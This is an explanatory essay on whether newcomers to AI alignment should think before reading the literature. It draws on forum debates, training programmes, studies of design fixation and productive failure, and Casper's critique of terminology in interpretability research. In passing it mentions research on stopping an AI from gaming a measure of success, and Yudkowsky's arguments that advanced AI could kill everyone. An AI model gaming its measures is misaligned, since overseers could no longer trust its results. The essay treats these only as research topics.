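# Read the Existing Literature First or Think Fresh? Advice to New AI Alignment Researchers

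## The debate and the reasons each side gives

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Some of it appears at academic machine learning conferences, and much of it appears on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where researchers post their work without formal peer review. "Forum research" is alignment work by people who publish mainly on those two sites or belong to groups closely tied to them.

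People entering the field get conflicting advice about how to start. Some researchers recommend working on a problem unaided before reading what others have written about it. Others recommend reading early, since a newcomer who skips the literature may spend months on an idea that somebody has already published or refuted. A second dispute is about forum research as a whole. Critics such as the machine learning researcher Stephen Casper argue that parts of it have reinvented or renamed existing academic work. The disputes are connected, because a community whose newcomers never read the literature would repeat much old work without noticing.

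The terms "anchoring" and "preparadigmatic" come up constantly in this debate. Anchoring means staying close to the first ideas one meets when forming later ones. A preparadigmatic field has no shared account of its problems, methods and standards. *AI Risk Intro 2*, a forum introduction to alignment, applies the word to the whole subject. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, illustrates it in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) with the historian Thomas Kuhn's account of optics before Newton. Each writer on optics felt obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and in their books these writers argued with rival schools as much as they studied nature.

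In 2019 Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong contributor, raised the first dispute on the site by asking, "Under what circumstances is 'don't look at existing research' good advice?" His question implies that the advice is sometimes good. The reasons it could be good and its drawbacks both need explaining.

### Reasons for thinking first

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, has said that he began by thinking about a problem alone, ignoring existing work as far as he could, and asking what was confusing about it and what a solution would look like. He worked from concrete cases, made far more simplifying assumptions than he could defend, and reduced them later. He left the mathematics until he had an insight worth formalising. Then he tried to break his idea, worked out why it broke, and repeated the process.

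Looking back, Turner thought this had kept him from anchoring, a reason that could hold in any field. He also expected existing work on alignment to be confused and unhelpful, so he thought hard thinking would do better. He limited this second reason to young fields and to questions that need philosophy, and did not expect it to hold in physics or abstract algebra. He also did not think it sensible to work on logical uncertainty (how confident to be in mathematical statements nobody has proved) without knowing propositional logic.

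It is hard to have good evidence that the literature is poor without reading some of it. Turner concluded almost at once that "responsibility for outcomes" has no simple core, without looking at the philosophy papers he assumed must exist, and he later judged that skipping them was right. He may have been right, but nobody compared this with reading the papers first. He has since added a note to his account saying that, as of 2024, it no longer describes how he does research.

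The idea is older than alignment research. In his talk *You and Your Research*, the Bell Labs mathematician Richard Hamming advised researchers to get a problem reasonably clear and then refuse to look at any answers until they had thought it through. He also told them to keep up with their field, chiefly to find out what the problems were. This division between reading for problems and reading for solutions is hard to keep in alignment, because many who favour thinking first regard the field's statement of its problems as the part most likely to be wrong.

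The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment theory since before the field had a name, gave a different reason in its *Alignment Research Field Guide* (2019). MIRI wrote the guide for local research groups whose basic expenses it helped cover, but offered it to anyone who wanted to get involved. The guide argues against the view of research as "study, then contribute". There is always more to learn, and newcomers cannot tell in advance how much they need, so people who take this view may keep studying indefinitely and come to rely on authority.

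In its place MIRI proposed a procedure that a group could try in an afternoon:

1. Write a list of questions, concentrating on what you do not know how to do. If none come to mind, assume that you can solve the whole problem, and write out the solution until you get stuck.
2. Pick the question that interests you most.
3. Write down everything you think you know about it and everything you think you don't, without worrying yet whether it is true.
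4. Turn those notes into claims that are definitely true or false, looking for the simplest case that still confuses you.

The questions then determine when to go back and read papers. MIRI saw nothing inherently wrong with reading, even for a broad overview, provided that readers kept track of what they could and could not do themselves. For the field's sake, it also did not want a hundred bright people starting from identical assumptions, and asked for "a field full of explorers, not exploiters". Research efforts that rest on the same idea tend to succeed or fail together. This argument can justify advice that is bad for the person who takes it. A newcomer who wants the best chance of being right might do well to adopt the most respected agenda, while the field might still gain more from an independent attempt that will probably fail.

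A forum list of seven traps for new alignment researchers starts with the belief that they must be up to date on the literature before contributing their own ideas. The list recommends writing down naive hypotheses early, because many people find it easier to come up with certain kinds of new ideas before reading, and find other people's framings hard to ignore afterwards. The advice is mild, since the list also calls staying up to date useful and ends by warning that one can go too far the other way on every item. One commenter asked how anyone knew that such advice would produce a productive field, and not merely people who resembled its admired members. The commenter pointed out that many researchers with interesting contributions had doctorates, and that nobody had solved alignment by the recommended route either.

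Wentworth's reason, in a comment of 2019, depends neither on anchoring nor on the literature being bad: trying a problem first makes it easier to study later. His example was 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. One has a set of true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, each satisfied when at least one of three stated things holds, and must decide whether any assignment of values satisfies every condition at once. Someone who has tried to write a fast general method for this, and watched several attempts fail, comes to the textbook knowing what the difficulty feels like. The benefit survives even if the attempt produces nothing new, and it should appear in mature subjects as well as young ones. It also assumes that the student will open the textbook. (Wentworth has since reported on trainees at MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors.)

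### Reasons for reading early

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, grants that working from first principles teaches more, but he objects that rederiving a field takes far longer than reading about it. He argues that readers can instead learn to spot flaws in other people's arguments, which gives them much of the independence that the thinking-first camp wants. This part of the disagreement is factual. Shah's alternative will not work if early reading anchors people so badly that they miss the flaws everyone in the field shares, but if people can learn to read critically, months of unaided work add rather little.

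Shah does want researchers to have a model of their own, and has given an arithmetical reason. Suppose that Bob would bet on Alice being right that work on robustness matters more than work on impact regularisation (penalising an AI system for large side effects). Bob does not share the understanding that leads Alice to think so. He might have a 1% chance of making valuable progress on robustness, and a 50% chance on impact regularisation, which he does understand. Following Alice pays only if progress on robustness is worth more than fifty times as much:

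0.01 × (value of robustness progress) > 0.50 × (value of impact regularisation progress)

That is unlikely, so Bob should work from his own model even though he suspects hers is better. But Bob could have built his model partly by reading, and the example would still hold. Advice to "form your own views" often comes with advice to "avoid the literature", but the argument supports only the first.

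Reading early can also save time. A researcher can spend two weeks trying to work out something that the right review article would have settled in an afternoon. *How to succeed as an early stage researcher*, advice drawn from time at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, goes further and recommends fitting into an established line of work. It advises newcomers to look at existing papers and ask what they could add, which also teaches them which problems senior people find important. The reasoning is that beginners do not yet have a well-developed sense of what is interesting. MIRI told newcomers to ask what their own questions were, but on this view those questions are not yet much good.

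Wentworth's guide quotes with approval an observation by Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, that most people who set out in a direction no one has tried end up in the most obvious direction, which everyone else has tried. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to be original by not reading the literature. People thinking on their own start from what they already know, so those who have the same training and read the same blogs will often have the same first idea. Without the literature, they have no way of finding that out.

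Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, replied to Sotala with a rule meant to keep both benefits, which was to think about the problem oneself, then read what others have done, and then synthesise the two. In her view, thinking first is of little use to someone who does not understand the question, cannot see why anyone would ask it, or lacks data the answer depends on. Reading may be redundant for someone who has definitively solved the problem, though this usually happens only where the standard of success is very clear, as with a proof or a program one can run. Even then, she advised suspicion of anyone who has easily proved what others consider a hard open problem. She said that how long to spend thinking alone depends on how fast one can realistically expect to make progress and how far others have probably got.

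Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher trained in theoretical physics, agreed with the rule but complained about how the community follows it. He said people think first but then skip the reading, give up when it gets hard, or fail to combine what they read with their own ideas. In the last case, they keep their private vocabulary and credit themselves with things that outsiders already knew. His complaint connects Sotala's question to the dispute over reinvention. If Kulveit is right, thinking first does little harm unless people treat it as the whole job.

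### Wentworth and Yudkowsky on reading

Wentworth's guide to independent research recommends both thinking fresh and reading. He argues that alignment lacks even the right frames for its problems, so it needs people who are not committed to senior researchers' strategies. He asks newcomers to say what the field's most important problems are and how they propose to solve them. He also tells them they will probably have to read quite a bit, both to learn which strategies others have tried without success and to pick up enough jargon to explain themselves. He recommends skimming a range of approaches and reading more deeply about those closest to their own.

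Wentworth's answer to Shimi's problem is to learn things that others in the field don't know. He drew on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. He advises anyone whose idea seems new but uses only programming, a bit of machine learning and the usual blogs to write it up, but not to be surprised if it already exists. He wants newcomers to develop their own framing, using material that comes largely from reading, much of it outside alignment.

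Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and wrote much of LessWrong's early material. In *Cached Thoughts* (2007), he compares the mind to a computer that stores results and looks them up instead of recomputing them. In his example, a man remembers a neighbour's offhand theory of how to remove a chimney, acts on it years later, and regrets it. Yudkowsky suspects the man would have examined the idea harder if it had been his own. But he also insists that nobody could rebuild the wisdom of even a hunter-gatherer tribe in one lifetime. He asks people to look at an inherited conclusion as if it had just occurred to them, and allows that the standard answer may turn out to be the best one. Researchers can do this with every paper they read.

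The harsher passage is in Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), which lists reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He writes that he "figured this stuff out using the null string as input" (the null string is a programmer's term for empty text). He adds that he finds it hard to expect real alignment work from someone who waited for others to supply a persuasive argument. He later says that reading his list cannot make anyone a core alignment researcher, because that takes the ability to write such a list unprompted.

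These claims are about a talent for finding difficulties unprompted. Yudkowsky admits that he does not know how to teach it, so the passage is a poor study guide. Neither text tells people not to read. He concedes in the same list that gifted people who have "done their reading" have better odds, and he tells anyone who lacks the basic concepts to find a different introduction first.

In *Part 2 - rant on LW culture about how to do research*, however, a forum member called Loppukilpailija, then starting an alignment programme, objected that such remarks suggest one should sit down and work out how to align a superintelligence instead of doing normal research. Loppukilpailija had ended up doing nothing, or something only tangentially useful, and then saw that alignment researchers relied heavily on prior results and improved on them. A commenter replied that nothing in the criticised remarks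 discourages building on existing work, since one can read everything while constructing one's own arguments. This is correct about the texts, but Loppukilpailija had said from the outset that the post concerned the effect of the remarks, not the intentions behind them. The only evidence here for that effect is Loppukilpailija's own testimony.

The forum researcher TsviBT has since given nearly the advice that people attribute to Yudkowsky. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025) recommends Yudkowsky's less mathematical writing, then adds, "I would suggest not reading very much more." TsviBT argues that the field has failed even to state its important problems, so there is no list of them to read. The advice covers only the hardest questions about designing minds, and TsviBT still tells researchers to study what others have learned, while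 deferring as little as possible, and to break proposals from the literature as well as their own. TsviBT says that the advice is given without evidence and is based on about a decade of attempts on the problem and some mentoring of unknown success.

### What the advice depends on

Some parts of alignment research are more mature than others, though this may always have been true. TsviBT wrote in 2025 that nobody was remotely close to knowing how to look for a solution. According to Robert Wiblin's report of their 2026 interview, Shah described a team whose bottleneck had moved from finding the ideal approach to getting obviously useful measures working inside a complicated organisation. A newcomer to Shah's kind of work who began by ignoring existing methods would waste everyone's time, but far less work exists for a newcomer who wants to know what values are and how a machine might have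 them.

Advice in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it, falls somewhere between the two sides. In September 2025 a MATS mentor in that area advised newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics and then learn by doing research, starting with throwaway projects of one to five days. The mentor warned against reading papers for months before writing any code, but also warned that beginners often take up lines of work the field has already tried and dropped. Tools built on language models, the mentor added, have made literature searches so easy that there is much less excuse for repeating a known result. Here the alternative to reading is experiment, which neither side of the older argument discussed much. Easier searching also makes the reading step in Kosoy's rule easier, at least the part that involves finding out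 whether something exists.

Experiments also catch mistakes. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* advises people who believe they have discovered something with a chatbot's help to design an experiment that could prove the idea false before they ask anyone for feedback, because most novel scientific ideas are false. Someone with a proof checker or a quick experiment can work for a while without knowing the literature. The core problems have no such test, so a researcher's main protection is knowing how earlier attempts went wrong. This is a problem for the thinking-first camp, because their case is strongest where the field is least mature, and that is also where someone working alone will find it hardest to discover that they are mistaken.

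Thinking first need not take months. Some researchers spend between fifteen minutes and an hour sketching their own model of a question before they open the literature, so they lose little time even if the sketch is worthless. A commenter on *Cached Thoughts* pointed out that a community could divide the longer work. If 100 people each re-examine ten received conclusions, they cover 1,000, and if one in a hundred turns out differently, they have only ten surprises to share. This assumes that people read each other's results and that no two people choose the same conclusion, though Shimi's remark about obvious directions is a reason to doubt that their choices would be so spread out.

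Last, the right approach depends on what the person is trying to do. Shah distinguishes forming true beliefs from contributing new ideas. A commenter who agreed with him argued that somebody in charge of safety strategy, or briefing a government, should find out what the leading researchers believe and why. A researcher whose job is to produce ideas for others to filter might start elsewhere, since new ideas tend to come to people who hold an unusual subset of what the community knows. Whether the answer is already in print matters a great deal to someone who wants to contribute, but not to someone who only wants to learn, for whom an hour or a week of failed effort is practice. People who have done the reading then have to filter the new ideas.

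## What happens when people think before they read

Wentworth (2022), in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*, argued that most newcomers to alignment have the same ideas, so funding many of them does not amount to making many unrelated bets. Some people had called for such bets that year, arguing that alignment had enough money to fund nearly everyone who wanted to try it. As in venture capital, they said, a few researchers would do most of the valuable work, and funders could not tell in advance who they would be.

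Wentworth guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first propose some version of "train an AI to help with aligning AI". The AI might interpret another model's internals or look for problems in its plans. People who know less of the standard arguments tend to suggest training on human feedback, or fixing problems until no more appear. Those with a theoretical background tend to reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers someone's goals from their behaviour, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a machine serves a human whose goals it must infer. His own first idea was a variant of CIRL.

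He called this highly subjective and did not publish a count. But he had met many newcomers, and what he saw fits Shimi's remark about obvious directions.

### What it costs when newcomers agree

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that twenty newcomers each back a research direction with a 5% chance of success. If the twenty directions are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

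1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Now suppose that fifteen of the twenty, or 75%, choose the same direction. Only six directions remain, and the chance falls to

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

This assumes that fifteen people working on one direction are no more likely to succeed than one. They would probably do somewhat better, but to make up the whole loss they would have to raise the direction's chance of success from 5% to about 54%, which they can't do if the idea is wrong.

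The example also assumes that the popular direction is no more promising than the others, though an idea may be obvious because it is good. It also counts "train an AI to help" as one direction. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that these ideas are "entire research topics unto themselves" and are neither crazy nor bad. If the fifteen split evenly among three independent topics, there are eight directions and the chance is 34%. The three topics would not be fully independent, though, since each relies on an AI assistant that people can trust.

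All this is a difficulty for MIRI's hope of a field full of explorers.

### The MATS exercises

Wentworth guessed that most newcomers take about five years to get from their first bad idea to something plausibly useful. He wanted to shorten that time by having them attack their own plans, not by having them think less. In one exercise, "builder/breaker", one person proposes a plan, another describes a way it could fail, and the first repairs or replaces it. He also thought background knowledge helped. Philosophers seemed to him to progress unusually fast, and he estimated that his own five years on neighbouring problems had saved him perhaps three or four, though he didn't think that saving alone justified them. He expected slower progress from people who go straight into the technical details of one approach, which is the same worry about anchoring.

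In the summer of 2022 he trained about a dozen people through MATS. They argued in teams, and he encouraged them to switch problems, which most did several times. They spent two days learning to imagine what he would say about an idea, an exercise he called "train a shoulder John", and a third day doing the same with Yudkowsky. His "very tentative and subjective impression" was that the programme saved the median participant about three years, meaning that their project ideas were about as good as those of a typical person three years further on.

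There was no control group, and a dozen people who spend a summer on alignment would learn something even without the exercises. Wentworth ran the training and also judged the results. The participants had spent two days learning to predict his judgements, so part of the improvement may be that their ideas came to match his taste. The report is a good reason to try the exercises, but the three-year figure is too unreliable to plan around.

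Radford Neal, a commenter, doubted the method. Neal pictured a newcomer proposing ideas to a mentor, who rejects each with a reason, until the newcomer reaches an idea nobody has had. But one of the mentor's reasons might be wrong, and a newcomer used to hearing such dismissals may never notice. Neal thought a dismissal in a paper was easier to question than one from a mentor in conversation, which is an argument for reading that neither camp usually makes. Wentworth answered that he gives mentees very little feedback on their ideas, because he does not want them to defer to him, and that the exercises work best among peers. This addresses deference to a mentor but does less to prevent mistaken dismissals, since peers who have all read the same few essays can share a mistake.

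Kulveit objected to the imagined advisers. He thought alignment research had probably suffered from too many people having an imagined Yudkowsky in their heads, pushing them towards a crude version of Yudkowsky's concepts. Wentworth replied that he had chosen the exercise to keep an adviser's views separate from the participant's own. When he disagreed with participants, several told him that their imagined Wentworth had already raised the same objection, so their views evidently differed from his. He admitted that this was not quite direct evidence. People can reject someone's conclusions and still think with that person's concepts, which was what Kulveit was complaining about.

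### Was the common idea a bad one?

Other commenters thought the field abandons ideas too early. One worried that people reject an idea because it isn't guaranteed to work, when they should ask whether it is guaranteed to fail. Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, said it is very hard to reason correctly about this without experiments. Wentworth replied that a plan that breaks at the first surprise will fail in practice, and that nobody can prove an idea hopeless in a preparadigmatic field. He therefore thought most people should drop ideas that look unlikely to work, with perhaps one or two people continuing on each so that the field's bets are more varied.

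The most common of his bad ideas in 2022 was that AI should help with research, which alignment researchers now use it to do. In 2026 *AFFINE a retrospective*, written by the organisers of a month-long alignment seminar, said that the field was on course to leave the alignment of superintelligence to weaker AI systems. It said models were getting very good at well-specified problems where a tool can check the answer, such as coding and technical mathematics. It also quoted Abram Demski, one of the seminar's mentors, who felt that a recent Claude model had passed "some sort of tipping point" in how far it could help.

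The organisers did not welcome this. They argued that even if people can make such systems trustworthy, it is very hard to evaluate intellectual work that one could not do oneself, and the systems will be weakest where nobody has yet framed the problem properly. They expected progress to depend on people who understand the problem, but gave no measurements to support this forecast. They also run a seminar to train such people.

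"Bad idea" was therefore too harsh a label for a research topic, and Hubinger's description has held up better. As a complete plan for alignment, the idea still has the weakness that made people wary, which is that someone has to check the assistant's work. Neal's worry also looks more serious, because a training programme that talked every newcomer out of the idea in 2022 would have kept people away from work the field now needs.

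### Three attempts to get fresh ideas

Shoshannah Tekofsky, who has a doctorate in modelling the behaviour of video game players, came to alignment in 2022 after reading Yudkowsky's list of lethalities. Someone advised her to read the existing literature for a year or two before developing ideas of her own. She called this advice "absolutely backward" in an interview with Akash, a forum member. After some part-time reading, she published "Naive Hypotheses on AI Alignment", a post of her first ideas for solving the problem. She argued that a young field leaves obvious things undone because everyone assumes somebody else is doing them, and that a community can filter crazy ideas more easily than it can produce them.

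A few months later, with a research grant, she set out what she expected from exploring. Tekofsky (2022), in *Research Principles for 6 Months of AI Alignment Studies*, estimated where she would end up if she aimed at unknown paths and if she aimed at known ones:

| Where she would end up | Aiming at unknown paths | Aiming at known paths |
|---|---|---|
| Useful path, already known | 10% | 80% |
| Useful path, new | 10% | 1% |
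| Dead end, already known | 20% | 10% |
| Dead end, new | 60% | 9% |

She said these numbers describe her intuitions more than reality. By her estimates, exploring makes a new and useful discovery ten times as likely, but cuts the chance of ending up anywhere useful from 81% to 20%. She thought exploring was still worthwhile because a new dead end also helps other people if someone writes it down, and because nobody knows whether the "useful" known paths really are useful. Even when exploring, she gave herself a 30% chance of ending up somewhere other people had already been.

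The attempt produced a public record of her thinking and a grant, and her later posts explored how groups of people could combine their intelligence to make progress on alignment. In the interview with Akash, however, she focused on what goals an AI should have and how to stop it from gaming a measure of success, which are among the oldest questions in the field. This is one volunteer's experience, and she had read some of the literature before she began, so it is weak evidence about whether people are more original when they haven't read earlier work.

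In 2022, Adam Shimi tried something similar with a group. He ran Refine, an incubator at the London company Conjecture, to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own. In his plan, *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, he attributed the shortage of such people partly to a lack of feedback for newcomers and partly to the false belief that they needed a machine learning background or had to master mathematics and philosophy.

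Five people took part, and Shimi scored the result as zero out of five. Two were pursuing research bets that did not differ radically from established approaches, and a third was still building theirs. The fourth had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and the fifth felt they needed more training. The participants had also published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. The forum's page on *Refine*, edited by Ruby and Bagiński, lists one on treating AI safety as a problem in safety engineering and another on tying a model's internal representations to human ones. All five participants said they would highly recommend the programme.

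Five people are too few to show much. If each had a 10% chance of developing a radically new agenda, the programme would still have produced none 59% of the time. Shimi's diagnosis is more useful than the result. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), he explained that he had advertised on effective altruism and rationalist websites and chat groups, so he recruited people who were alike in many ways and had no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. He also wished he had begun by having participants look for flaws in models of alignment and take a "sweeping tour of the state of the art". So even for a programme devoted to new ideas, he wanted more reading at the start and participants who had read different things before they arrived.

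The AFFINE seminar tried again in 2026, with thirty participants, a month of talks and peer tutoring, and no required output. At first, participants did not believe that no output was required and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. In *AFFINE a retrospective*, the organisers reported that participants rated the seminar's effect on their model of the alignment problem at 8.6 out of 10. Nobody compared participants with people who had stayed at home and read, and the ratings don't measure whether participants' ideas were new. Like Shimi, the organisers now want to introduce the hard problems and the gaps in existing models at the start.

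They were reacting to a common pattern in training. Another forum writer, who had spoken one-to-one with roughly 75 fellows from five AI safety and governance programmes, complained in 2026 that many could not reconstruct the case for AI risk without appealing to authority, and admitted to the same weakness. The writer blamed the programmes' format, in which fellows spend 8 to 12 weeks on a mentor's agenda and need a paper to show employers. The impression came mostly from governance fellows, and the writer allowed that understanding might come through doing research. But fellows who cannot reconstruct the case have adopted its conclusions without thinking first or reading carefully, and more reading of the same kind would not fix that.

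### What examples do to originality

Psychologists and design researchers have tested anchoring directly. In 1991 Jansson and Smith asked people, mostly engineering students, to design things such as a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people or a spill-proof coffee cup. Only half saw a picture of an existing solution. According to *Exposure effects in design idea generation*, a later paper on the same effect, those who saw the picture reproduced its features abnormally often on all four problems. Some of the features were deliberate faults that contradicted the brief, and people copied them even after the experimenters told them not to. Researchers call this design fixation, and it is close to what Turner feared from reading early.

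A later paper, *Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015), combined 43 studies and found mixed effects. People who saw examples produced fewer categories of ideas and stayed closer to the examples, but their ideas were more novel than those of people who saw none. Solutions also tended to be better the more closely people copied the examples. Examples helped more when they were few and uncommon, and a single uncommon example helped most. Sio and colleagues suggest that such an example leads people to search one remote area deeply instead of moving between several.

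The average combines conflicting results. *Inspiration and fixation*, a review of 25 studies with a similar design, found that their methods and results varied widely. One explanation is that some examples restrict people's ideas while others stimulate them, which *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design* (Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues, 2011) set out to examine. In a styling experiment published in 2024, designers who saw closely related products expressed the intended character more coherently than designers who saw none, and their designs were about as original.

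Training may also reduce fixation. In *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, Maier, Onarheim and Friis-Olivarius gave 12 teams of master's students three of Jansson and Smith's problems. Teams that first learned about fixation copied fewer features than the control group (p = 0.025). The sample is small, but the result is some support for Shah's hope that readers can learn to resist what they read.

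If these results carry over, newcomers who want to be original should be careful about what they read first. A survey of the leading agendas gives them several common examples, which are the less helpful kind, while one unusual paper from another field might help them. The drop in variety matters more for the field than for the individual, because a hundred people who read the same introduction may each have better ideas but explore less as a group. The experimenters did not measure this combined effect. They also used problems such as designing a bicycle rack, where a judge could recognise a good solution. Copying from good examples improves a design, but nobody yet knows which alignment agendas are good ones to copy.

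### What a failed attempt does for learning

Education researchers have often tested the claim behind Wentworth's 3-SAT example, that trying a problem makes it easier to study afterwards. In a method called productive failure, students attempt a problem that depends on a concept they have not met. They usually fail, and the teacher then explains the concept by comparing their attempts with the standard solution. A control group gets the explanation before the problem.

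*When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies, mostly of school pupils and undergraduates learning mathematics. Students who tried a problem before being taught understood concepts and applied them to new problems better, by an average of 0.36 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). The average student in this group did better than about 64% of those taught first. In the 51 comparisons that tested how well students carried out procedures, the order made no clear difference (−0.03, interval −0.20 to 0.15). Pupils in the second to fifth grades did better with instruction first, perhaps because they knew too little to make useful attempts.

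The true effect may be smaller than 0.36. Kapur developed productive failure, and the search covered only articles that cited his main papers on it. When Sinha and Kapur corrected for unpublished studies, their estimate rose to 0.87, which is surprising because journals usually favour positive results. According to Data Colada, a blog on research methods, most published effects are overestimates, often by a lot. In about half of the comparisons, the researchers had not assigned students at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as having different teachers.

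ETH Zurich, where Kapur works, has used the method over a whole course, with optional problems before five key lectures each semester. About 60% of students did them. *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021), the university's account, reports that their pass rate was 20 percent higher than the usual 55 percent. But keen students are more likely to do optional work, so some of the gap would probably have appeared without the problems.

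Newer work has not settled the size of the effect. *Fail, flip, fix, and feed* (Kapur, Hattie and colleagues, 2022) examined 46 meta-analyses of a related method, flipped learning, in which students meet new material before class and practise in class. It found that enthusiasm for flipped learning far exceeded the evidence, but it did not retest whether students should try a problem before or after the lesson.

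All these students learned something their teachers already knew, so the results support trying first as a way to understand existing work but give no evidence that it leads to new ideas. The students also always got the lesson after trying, so a newcomer who thinks first and never reads is following only half of the productive failure method. The benefit was larger when the teacher built on the students' own attempts, which a mentor can do but a paper can't. The youngest pupils' results suggest that someone who knows almost nothing about alignment should learn the basics before trying, much as Kosoy advised.

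The experiments were also short, most lasting between a few hours and a few days, including tests. A newcomer who spends an hour on a problem before reading the literature is doing roughly what those students did, but none of these researchers tested the effect of avoiding the literature for six months.

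## Does forum research repeat academic machine learning?

If many newcomers skip the literature, their field should contain work that repeats earlier research. In 2023 Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, looked for such work in interpretability, which includes mechanistic interpretability. He published a forum post on the blind spots of what he called the AI safety interpretability community, a few groups connected by personal relationships and the Alignment Forum. He included teams at AI companies, so much of the work he criticised is forum research only in the broader sense that closely tied groups produced it.

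Casper had often heard people in this community advise junior researchers to dive into projects rather than focus much on reading. He agreed that nothing replaces working on projects, but he thought the advice made the community insular, which was also Kulveit's complaint. In an interpretability survey he had co-written, one of the 21 subsections was about circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task inside a network, although circuits were arguably the community's most popular subject. The community's own work made up a significant part of only four subsections.

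The count is evidence that the community made a narrow set of correlated bets, but not that it repeated academic research, since specialists can ignore most of a field without redoing any of it.

People who accuse a field of "reinventing" things may mean that researchers published a result someone else already had, renamed an old concept, or failed to cite related work. Repeating a result wastes effort unless someone wanted a replication, while a new name or a missing citation may do little harm. One commenter asked Casper for a case of repetition, where work claimed as new was already in a particular earlier paper, but Casper's main example doesn't quite fit that description.

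### Entanglement, polysemanticity and superposition

The example concerns neurons that respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Casper traced the older term for this kind of mixing, "entanglement", to a 2012 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, and a large literature on disentangling networks followed. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues described the list of numbers that represents a word with several meanings as a superposition of those meanings. In 2017 Chris Olah and colleagues described neurons that detect unrelated features, and in 2020 they called these neurons "polysemantic" and also used the word "superposition".

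According to Casper, these two papers by Olah and colleagues mentioned entanglement once, without a citation, although it was then the more standard term. He acknowledged that *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) discussed related work much more thoroughly. His complaint is fair for the earlier papers. Whether Olah's group had renamed an old concept depends on what the terms mean.

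Suppose a network has two neurons and must represent an object's height h and width w. One neuron holds (h + w)/√2 and the other holds (h − w)/√2. Both neurons respond to both quantities, so the representation is entangled, but it keeps all the information. Dividing the sum of the two neurons' values by √2 gives h, and dividing their difference by √2 gives w. Disentanglement research looks for a separate coordinate for each underlying factor, such as height or width.

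Now suppose that the two neurons must represent three features, A, B and C. The network can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To find out how strongly a feature is present, one multiplies the neurons' values by the two numbers in that feature's direction and adds the results. Since the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, each feature reads as −0.5 along the others:

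| Features present | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the network treats negative readings as zero, it recovers A perfectly when A is alone. When A and B occur together, it recovers both at half strength, and when all three occur, it outputs zero for each. Rotating the coordinates can't fix this, because a plane can contain only two perpendicular directions. The arrangement works only when features seldom occur together. If the features occur independently, two or more coincide in about 3 cases out of 10,000 when each is present 1% of the time, and in half of all cases when each is present half the time.

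Researchers can look for this interference directly. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes 100 small networks that each had to pass 20 features through five neurons. The paper calculates the readings for every pair of features, as in the first row of the table, and counts any reading of one feature along another as interference.

Superposition is therefore the hypothesis that neurons look mixed because the network has more features than coordinates, while entanglement is the mixing itself, whatever its cause. Casper came close to this distinction in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, when he said that "entanglement", the older term, covered superposition and any other failure of neurons and concepts to match one to one. "Polysemantic" does rename something that people working on entanglement already studied, but "superposition" adds a claim about its cause.

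That claim has its own precedents, mostly outside the disentanglement literature. Arora's group had already used the word "superposition" for a similar idea. Casper also cited a 1989 paper by Simon Thorpe on how a representation can hold more concepts than it has dimensions. Another precedent is compressed sensing, a method for recovering a signal that is mostly zeros from fewer measurements than it has entries. *Toy Models of Superposition* compares superposition with compressed sensing in detail. Mathematicians had already proved how few measurements are enough, and the paper uses their results to put an upper limit on how much superposition its small networks could achieve.

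Compressed sensing usually assumes we know how the signal was compressed, but nobody knows this for a trained network. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) therefore recommends sparse coding, an older technique that infers both the signal and how it was compressed.

Casper's best example of repetition was softmax linear units, which Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 to make neurons easier to interpret. The method makes neurons in a layer compete to be active. Researchers working on disentanglement had already used this kind of competition, called lateral inhibition, for the same purpose. Filan pointed out that "Softmax Linear Units" mentions lateral inhibition by name. Casper agreed that Elhage and colleagues probably knew of the earlier work, and said his concern was the community around them, which heard a great deal about this method and little about the alternatives. When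 Filan asked which outside work deserved more attention, Casper doubted that he had a good answer. He mentioned a list he had made of 21 or 22 papers with methods useful to engineers, most of them by people outside the community, but called it subjective and incomplete.

Casper's post justifies a narrower criticism than the one he made. Olah's group coined a term for something that already had a name and said too little about earlier research, so a newcomer who searches only for "superposition" may miss ten years of work on methods for separating mixed representations. But Casper didn't show that the theory in *Toy Models of Superposition* had already been published.

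### Casper's other examples

Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a small classifier on a language model's internal activity, using pairs of statements, one true and one false, without labels showing which is which. Casper thought "contrastive probing" was a better name, because researchers call such classifiers probes and had already trained some without labels. He called his objections to the name and to the word "unsupervised" nitpicks. They concern naming and citation, and he didn't claim that anyone had used this exact method before.

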